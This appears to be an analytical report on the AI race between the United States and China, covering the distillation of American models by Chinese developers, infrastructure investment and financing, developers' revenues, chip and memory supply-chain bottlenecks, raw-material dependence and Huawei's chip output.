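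A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. It names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also says distillation greatly reduced their costs and development times, but gives no figures. But the models it lists as teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out more than five months after R1 and could only have contributed to later updates.

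China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that using US models to train Chinese ones is widespread and often quite open (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, November 2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train a large Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

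These papers mostly describe giving particular skills to existing models, often small ones, so they can't show how much distillation contributes to the best Chinese models. Reuters' sources disagreed about that. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

### When the teacher becomes harder to reach

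The American companies are now trying to make distillation harder. They look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another and check some customers more carefully. OpenAI and Google also hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part for training. Anthropic is working on ways to make answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Lambert doubts that any of this can stop distillation completely, because a company that sells answers to the public can't fully control what buyers do with them.

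Safeguards against distillation do seem to be having an effect. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work. Z.ai also missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards. If distillation contributed almost nothing, restricting access should not delay a flagship model. However, the reports rely on anonymous sources, and new American limits on renting chips abroad will make it difficult to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the chip limits from now on.

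The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects losing access to the leaders' models to be only a temporary setback. He expects it to hurt independent developers like Moonshot most, and large technology companies less because they have plenty of their own data. China has many experts who could write training examples, as American companies already pay people to do. This would take longer and cost more than distillation, so a follower could keep developing models but would save less.

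### Passing the teacher

A model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes overtake it. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus. Anthropic could choose the best of Opus's outputs and improve Sonnet quickly while Opus stayed the same.

A follower outside the company is in a weaker position because it can only learn from models that the leaders have released, while the leaders can train on stronger ones that they keep to themselves. To surpass the released models, the follower needs reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute in this training, and another model's answers can't replace them. After its success with Qwen, DeepSeek similarly wrote that further advances might still require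 stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The saving would also shrink as the follower caught up. A developer that matched the leaders would no longer have a better model to copy, and would have to pay for its own failed experiments as they do. It would struggle to keep up if it had only a tenth of their compute.

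## How much are the United States and China investing?

American companies are spending four to six times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as Chinese companies. Other published comparisons put the ratio as high as 23 to 1, largely because they count only part of each country's spending.

### Private investment

The ratio of 23 to 1 comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2025, investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States and $12.4 billion into those in China. These figures cover the kind of money that start-ups like OpenAI and Anthropic raise, but not what established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend from their own revenue. They also leave out much of the early spending on DeepSeek, whose parent is a hedge fund.

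Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese figure probably understates the total because it leaves out government guidance funds, which invest state money in industries that officials want to develop. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the index's figure for Chinese government funds is $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private total would bring it to about $20 billion and the ratio of U.S. to Chinese investment to 14 to 1. Local governments also help AI companies with cheap land and computing time, but this support is harder to count.

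The Chinese figure is out of date as well. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, but 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, partly by listing on the stock market. These numbers are from 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026), a Chinese article on a report by the research firm Rhodium Group. American developers still raise far more. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in early 2026 alone, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

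Private investment and capital expenditure overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. When an investor gives OpenAI a dollar, OpenAI may pay it to a cloud company, which spends it on servers.

### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is the better basis for comparison because it includes spending by the companies that buy most of the chips. The table gives spending in the third quarter of 2026 and plans for the whole year. The American figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the Chinese figures come from 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), a report on the companies' results. The conversions here use 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Rhodium Group's estimates.

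| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Tencent | 81 billion yuan ($12 billion) | |
| Alibaba | 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | |

This excludes Oracle, the fifth large American builder. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that the five companies together expected to have spent about $750 billion on AI data centers by the end of the year.

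ByteDance doesn't publish its accounts. The Chinese commentator Pei Pei guesses in 虎嗅's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) that ByteDance spent at least as much as Tencent in the second quarter. If so, the three Chinese companies together spent about $26 billion, or 15 percent of what the four American companies spent.

For the whole year, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates Chinese AI capital expenditure at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and American data center investment at around $800 billion, a little under six times as much. The Chinese estimate includes Huawei and the three state-owned telecom companies.

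The American total may be too high for a fair comparison, since it includes spending on things other than AI, such as ordinary cloud computing. About 65 percent of Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was for its cloud business, and the rest went on things like warehouses. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (December 2025) estimated that about three quarters of the five American companies' spending was for AI. Three quarters of the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about $550 billion, or four times the Chinese figure.

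Capital expenditure figures leave out some spending. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter, almost as much as its capital expenditure, but recorded them under operating cash flow. Leases are a bigger omission for American companies. The rating agency Moody's estimates that six of them have lease commitments of about $1.2 trillion for data centers, including over $820 billion for leases that have not begun, according to Caixin Global (2026).

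### The trend since 2024

American capital expenditure has grown about 70 percent a year since 2023. Chinese spending grew much more slowly in 2025, then doubled in 2026. The American column in the next table covers the total capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, plus Oracle in 2025. The Chinese column uses Rhodium Group's estimates for AI infrastructure.

| Year | American companies | Chinese companies | Chinese spending as share of American |
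|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | $51 billion | 21% |
| 2025 | about $440 billion | $69 billion | 16% |
| 2026 (planned) | $730 billion | $139 billion | 19% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1 trillion | $193 billion | 19% |

So China has roughly kept its share, but the gap in dollars has grown from about $200 billion in 2024 to $590 billion in 2026. The ratios are approximate. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites another Rhodium estimate that American companies invested ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies in 2025, whereas the figures above suggest about six times.

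Chinese investment grew weakly in 2025, but not mainly for lack of money. Rhodium Group attributes the fall in Tencent's spending that year to trouble getting AI chips. Spending recovered in 2026 as domestic chip production rose and Nvidia's H200 became easier to get, but a shortage of chips may limit it again. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business grew 53 percent in the latest quarter, but that its chief executive expects growth to slow to between 30 and 45 percent. Alibaba may also scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data centers until its own chips are ready.

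### What a dollar buys

Land, construction and engineers are cheaper in China, but most AI investment goes on equipment with a world market price. Converting China's figure to dollars by what money buys locally, as economists do to compare living standards, would roughly double it and exaggerate the country's spending power in AI.

Servers make up about 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center in the United States, according to Epoch AI. If a Chinese company paid the same for servers but half as much for everything else, its data center would cost 80 percent as much as an American one. China's $139 billion would then buy what $174 billion buys in the United States, and American investment would be about 4.6 times China's, rather than a little under 6 times.

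Even that assumes Chinese companies can buy equally good servers. They can't freely buy the American chips that offer the most computing per dollar, and this could cancel out their savings on buildings and staff.

Some of the growth also reflects higher prices. Alibaba said its capital expenditure rose 75 percent in the second quarter partly because chip components cost more and partly because of the timing of its purchases.

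Moody's expects American data centers to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 and Chinese ones 67 gigawatts, a much narrower gap than in spending. But these totals must include many data centers not built for AI, and a gigawatt of older or less efficient chips provides less computing power than a gigawatt of the newest ones.

### State funds and plans

The Chinese state puts most of its effort into chips and infrastructure rather than frontier developers. Guidance funds have collected commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That total covers electric cars, renewable energy and telecommunications as well as chips and AI, and it includes money that has been committed but not necessarily invested.

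The best-known chip fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". The government set up the fund's third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan to invest over many years. Google spent about as much on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and similar bodies provided about 25 percent of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. Their share of investment in chips and servers was 47 percent, and banks, most of them state-owned, provided another 14 percent. Rhodium expects any further increase in state investment to go to chips as well. A late entrant like Moonshot would benefit indirectly, through a better supply of chips, but would still have to find its own investors and customers.

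China's main planning targets are for the use of AI, not for investment in it. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets could create demand for Chinese models, but companies could meet them with models well behind the frontier.

### Who pays

Until recently, the large American companies paid for their data centers from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before investing. Epoch AI found that operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle had grown about 23 percent a year since the spring of 2023, while capital expenditure had grown 70 percent a year. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

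Expenditure grows 1.70-fold a year and cash flow 1.23-fold, so the ratio of expenditure to cash flow grows 1.38-fold a year. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that AI spending took 41 percent of the large American companies' operating cash flow in 2023. If that share grows 1.38-fold a year, it reaches 100 percent in a little under three years, which is reasonably close to Epoch AI's date.

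Epoch AI expected Alphabet to reach the crossover early in 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft a year after that. Alphabet and Meta got there sooner. Fitzgerald reports that both companies, along with Amazon, spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. One quarter is not enough to show a trend, and Alphabet was also paying a European fine and building up stocks of chips to sell. But the four companies' combined free cash flow (what remains after capital expenditure) was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

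All five companies were still profitable in mid-2026, because accounts spread the cost of a server over its working life. They are covering their cash shortfall by borrowing and selling shares. According to Rhodium Group, their net borrowing was $163 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. The Decoder reported that Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares.

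Chinese companies face the same squeeze on their cash, on a smaller scale. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of their cash comes from shopping and advertising, which bring in less when Chinese households cut spending. To raise money, they have relied on share sales and bank loans rather than bonds. Moody's considers financing much easier for American companies, which have higher share prices and a deeper bond market.

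Relative to their size, Chinese cloud companies are investing nearly as much as American ones. *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (金融界, 2026) cites Jefferies figures showing that their capital expenditure averaged 111 percent of cloud revenue over four quarters, compared with 119 percent in the United States. China's total is lower mostly because its cloud companies are smaller.

### American developers' revenue and commitments

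Customers eventually have to pay for these data centers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The total is inexact because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

According to its securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. But its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

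Anthropic will need to grow much more to meet its commitments of about $895 billion, which equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments due by the end of 2030 average well over its current revenue of $68 billion a year. Google, which sells computing to Anthropic, has itself committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. These sums also overlap, since some of what Anthropic has promised to pay will cover what its suppliers have promised to buy.

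### How Chinese developers earn money

Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张) breaks the figure down by company. As of September 2026, ByteDance had about $4 billion of annual AI revenue, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

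Chinese consumer AI apps have many users but bring in little money. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6 percent of MiniMax's app users paid anything, and the apps' gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) was under 5 percent. ChatGPT has a similar share of paying users, but its Plus plan costs $20 a month, while a subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12).

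Developers also charge other companies for access to their models. Open weights make this difficult, because any cloud company can run the same model and charge less. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash in August 2026, twelve competitors were selling it on the marketplace OpenRouter within a day, and 26 within three weeks. Use of the model rose 17 percent over that time, but Z.ai's share of that use fell from 88 percent to 22 percent. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

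Installing customized models for businesses and government bodies is more profitable. It provided 74 percent of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of almost 49 percent. But each customer needs its own installation and support, so the cost per customer doesn't fall much as the business grows. Z.ai has moved away from this work, which made up only 13.5 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

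Developers might use licensing fees to recover some of the revenue they lose by releasing open weights. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue. Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from Kimi K3. Courts might not enforce such a license, because the law hasn't settled whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

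The last source is indirect, as Alibaba and ByteDance can use AI to sell more cloud computing and improve their advertising. The figures above mostly leave out these gains, so both companies earn more from AI than the figures show, though outsiders can't tell how much more. Independent developers like Moonshot don't have such businesses to rely on.

Chinese companies' weak AI revenues make catching up harder to sustain. They are investing about 17 percent as much as American companies but earning about 10 percent as much from AI. Investors have covered the shortfall so far. Rhodium Group calculates that investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic and 34 for OpenAI.

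### Could the money run out?

AI-related stocks fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centers. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Another drop on December 4 left the Nasdaq slightly below its November 5 level.

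The November drop came too late to affect the plans in the first table. A week earlier, Amazon, Google and other large builders were promising even higher spending in 2027. Microsoft had just lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. A cut in the 2027 plans would be the first strong evidence that investors' doubts were reducing construction.

Lenders were willing to finance AI infrastructure earlier in the year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

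Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the protected debt, but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without protection. That difference comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of it exists because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Google gives similar support to the builders of five data centers, who borrowed another $15.2 billion.

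Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth. The Information, however, calls capital rather than compute the main bottleneck for the industry as a whole. It cites a projected need for 156 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, at a total cost approaching $7 trillion. Both could be right, since a leading developer can borrow on terms that smaller companies can't get. A newcomer without the backing of a company like Broadcom or Google would pay more to borrow, and might not be able to borrow at all.

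The Anthropic deals also concentrate risk on Broadcom, which would lose a major customer and owe the lenders money at the same time if Anthropic couldn't pay. Epoch AI published its study in August, so the deals provide little evidence of what lenders would accept after the autumn's losses.

A bust might lower the price of entry. If developers couldn't pay for their machines, lenders would sell or rent them for whatever they could get. Suppose that a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, that the leaders stop increasing its size for a year, and that chip rents halve. Matching the frontier would then cost $0.5 billion, instead of the $3.5 billion that the recent trend implies. After the telecom crash of 2001, internet companies similarly got cheap use of fiber-optic cable that earlier investors had paid for.

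But AI chips lose value within a few years, while fiber stays useful for decades, so chips bought cheaply after a crash would not be a bargain for long. Companies that still had plenty of cash, which might well include Microsoft and Google, would be best placed to buy them. Many late entrants would lose their funding in the same crash. Rhodium Group thinks further expansion by China's AI companies probably depends on the stock market. Export controls could also keep those companies from buying the cheap chips. The main beneficiary would be an entrant with unrestricted access to American chips and money that didn't depend on the markets, such as a European government or a Gulf state's investment fund.

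## Which parts of the chip supply chain does every entrant depend on?

Even a well-funded entrant has to get chips, and nearly all advanced AI chips outside China come from the same few manufacturers. Memory is the scarcest component, and by the autumn of 2026 some of these manufacturers had already sold most of their output for 2027.

### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the computing. Its performance depends partly on its process node, the generation of technology used to manufacture it, such as 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area, though the numbers no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

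The logic die gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The stacks sit beside the logic die on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of tiny copper connections that carry far more data than a circuit board could.

The lithography machines that print a chip's circuits can't make a die much larger than 850 square millimeters. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell gets around this limit by joining two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package.

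Large dies also have a lower yield, which is the share that work. Defects occur at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 67 percent of dies of 4 square centimeters work, but only 45 percent of dies twice that size. With 0.3 defects, the yields are 30 and 9 percent. A factory with an immature process therefore loses far more by making large dies. Real yields are higher than the formula gives, because designers can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest.

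### From design to data center

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That averages almost 6 million H100 equivalents a quarter, about three times what Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter. Amazon and AMD are smaller suppliers. Nvidia also has the most mature software, CUDA, which helps customers use more of a chip's theoretical performance. All these companies rely on design software from a few suppliers, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and Siemens in Germany.

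Manufacturing depends on lithography, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, layer by layer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced nodes need. The machines take a year or more to arrive after being ordered. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can print very fine details only by going over the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects.

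TSMC buys these machines and makes the logic dies for all four American designers. It had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A new plant takes years to bring into production. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

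Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Samsung may have since taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. These estimates are rough because Bernstein derived them from Korean export statistics.

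TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory on the interposer, a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers took nearly all of its capacity. TSMC expanded this capacity fairly quickly, and the shortage eased during 2025.

Finally, manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta build the chips into servers for data centers. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. In the United States, builders may also have to wait for a grid connection, transformers or gas turbines.

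### Why memory is the bottleneck

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the shortage moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. Newer chips have much more HBM than older ones. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In the second half of 2025, the four American designers used nearly all the world's HBM, even though export controls had by then largely removed Chinese buyers from the market.

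The next table shows how the designers' spending on components changed, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Memory now costs almost five times as much as the dies that do the computing. Component prices are mostly confidential, so memory's share of component spending in late 2025 could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

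Logic dies have been easier to get because AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025. Makers of phones, computers and networking equipment used much of the rest, so AI companies could get more capacity by outbidding them, without waiting for a new factory. This will get harder as AI takes a larger share. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3 nm process, which already brought in a third of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Supply chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) think TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more openly.

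Profit margins also suggest that memory is the scarcer part. TSMC's gross margin was 66 percent in the third quarter (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Micron's was 87 percent in the quarter it reported in early autumn, which means production cost 13 cents per dollar of sales.

The shortage has spread well beyond HBM. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), an article on figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reports that total DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times the figure a year earlier. Most of the increase came from higher prices, since shipments grew by only about 4 percent. Memory makers had moved production to HBM, which left less capacity for ordinary DRAM just as AI data centers began to need more of it too.

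Ordinary memory now competes with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for factory capacity. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, while revenue from the standard DDR memory used in servers and PCs rose sixfold. When SK Hynix had trouble getting customers to approve its newest HBM, it switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM. AI companies need both kinds. Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers have 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each central processor, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. At the third quarter's average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit, that much memory costs about $23,000.

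Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow a little over 20 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, or about 50 percent over the two years. If the computing power of new AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow sixfold in the same time. Newer chips may need less memory for the same amount of computing, but AI chips would probably still have to use memory that would otherwise go to phones and PCs.

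Micron's first new plant in Idaho should start producing wafers in mid-2027 and its second in late 2028. Its expansion in Japan is due in the second half of 2028, and its first New York plant in 2030. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung*.

Memory makers benefit when customers fear a shortage, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with some caution. But Counterpoint, which doesn't sell memory, also expects prices to stay high in 2027 because most of the big new plants won't open until 2028. Memory booms have often ended with too much capacity, and this one could too, but probably not before those plants are running.

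### Buying capacity years ahead

The largest buyers have responded by signing multi-year contracts. Micron announced 16 of them in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they run from 2026 to 2030 and commit customers to fixed volumes under strict pricing terms. The contracts are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay even if they no longer want the memory. The buyers included four large cloud companies, some medium-sized technology companies and nine smaller suppliers to the car industry.

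S&P Global (2026) reports that the agreements guaranteed Micron at least $100 billion in revenue. Customers backed them with $22 billion in financial commitments, made up of about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (payment guarantees from banks). On the same terms, an entrant that wanted $1 billion of memory would have to provide about $220 million in deposits and guarantees before it had a product to sell. By October, Micron had signed 26 agreements, and the financial commitments had grown to $32 billion. It had also agreed to sell most of its HBM for 2027 at significantly higher prices than in 2026.

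Other memory makers are doing the same. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding agreements. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that Samsung had signed five leading data center customers by July and was close to agreement with five more.

Supply chain sources cited in Han (2026), *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*, estimate that long-term agreements cover about 70 percent of capacity at both Korean companies and 60 percent at Micron. Micron expects its agreements to cover more than 35 percent of revenue through 2030. Micron's own figure is more reliable, but it is only a minimum and measures revenue rather than capacity.

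Smaller customers can evidently still get a contract, since over half of Micron's first 16 were with car suppliers. But car suppliers probably don't need HBM, and they know how much memory they will use in 2029, whereas a new AI developer can't be sure it will still exist then.

### How the shortage raises the cost of entry

Most newcomers buy or rent finished chips rather than buying memory themselves, so they have to queue for supply from Nvidia or a cloud company. Designing their own chips wouldn't help much, because they would then have to reserve wafers, packaging and memory separately, in competition with Nvidia and Google.

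Higher HBM prices add less to the cost of a data center than the 63 percent figure might suggest, because Epoch AI's component costs exclude networking, cooling, power equipment, buildings and the chip designer's profit. HBM for the four designers' chips cost around $30 billion in 2025, while the five largest American builders spent roughly $330 billion on AI infrastructure. If HBM doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, a new data center would cost perhaps a tenth more, and more still if server memory prices also rose.

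The cost of a frontier training run has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so a six-month delay in getting chips almost doubles the budget an entrant needs to match the leaders. The entrant could rent chips in the meantime, but rental prices have risen, and some of the companies renting them out are the ones it is trying to catch.

Long contracts also protect established buyers from some of the price increases. The research firm TrendForce estimates that price caps in these contracts cover about half of all DRAM purchases, according to 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. TrendForce still expects average contract prices, including HBM, to rise 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter. Buyers without a cap will bear more of that increase.

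These constraints apply to allied countries too, since being allowed to buy the chips doesn't secure early delivery. The European Union needs about 700,000 processors for its planned gigafactories, which Epoch AI's estimate puts at 12 percent of the number Nvidia expects to sell in 2026. Nvidia could supply that many over a few years and would probably welcome the order. But a European government is offering one large order, while Microsoft and Google place orders at least as large every year and can sign for five years at a time.

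### Taiwan and the factories elsewhere

TSMC still makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. The leaders would keep the chips they already owned, while a newcomer would have to rent computing power from them.

New factories are slowly reducing dependence on Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from the Arizona plant, but it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung is building an advanced plant in Texas, and the Japanese government is backing a new manufacturer, Rapidus. None of these projects is likely to replace Taiwan's output this decade. Memory supply is also concentrated, with two South Korean companies selling more than four fifths of all HBM.

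### What the West needs from China

The United States and its allies control most of the steps in making an advanced chip, but they rely on China for many of the raw materials. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 Rhodium Group report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, compares the two sides across eight layers of technology, converting market shares into scores from 0 to 4. The allies here are the rest of the G7 and the European Union, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

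| Layer | United States | Other allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

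The United States by itself scores barely higher than China in semiconductors, partly because the score averages equipment, materials and fabrication but leaves out chip design, where American companies lead. The narrow gap also reflects how much American chips depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

China's strongest position is in raw materials. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Chipmaking machines contain rare earth magnets, most of which need dysprosium and terbium, and China refines nearly all of both. In October 2025, China announced that it would require a license to trade, anywhere in the world, products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese dysprosium or terbium. It then delayed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce such a rule everywhere, but think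 the threat alone might win concessions.

The germanium market is small, but a shortage could delay the much larger build-out of AI data centers. Germanium is used in the core of fiber-optic cable, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium and restricted exports in 2023 in response to American chip controls. Other countries could produce more if data center companies promised to buy it, but new supply chains take time to develop. Rare earth mines outside China, for example, take about eight years to develop on average, longer than a chip factory takes to build.

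China's energy advantage mainly helps its own developers, because other countries don't need Chinese electricity to run their data centers. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centers with the best American chips, more than twice as much as the United States. Chinese chips use about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, which reduces the figure to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. That should still be enough to match American computing capacity, if China could get the chips to use the power.

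China's lead in connected devices, such as phones, drones and industrial robots, matters little to a company training a language model. It would matter more to a company that wanted to put its models into robots, since many of the parts and most of the assembly lines are in China. For an entrant that only needs a data center, the main risk is that China cuts off mineral supplies. That would also delay chips and cables for the leaders, but they already have large data centers running.

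## Can China make the AI chips it cannot buy?

China has the electricity for very large data centers, and its companies can raise money to build them, but they are short of chips. In 2026, Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. That is enough to train and run models some months behind the frontier. Matching the American companies would take far more, and few independent analysts expect Huawei to produce that much before 2030.

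### Huawei's output in 2026

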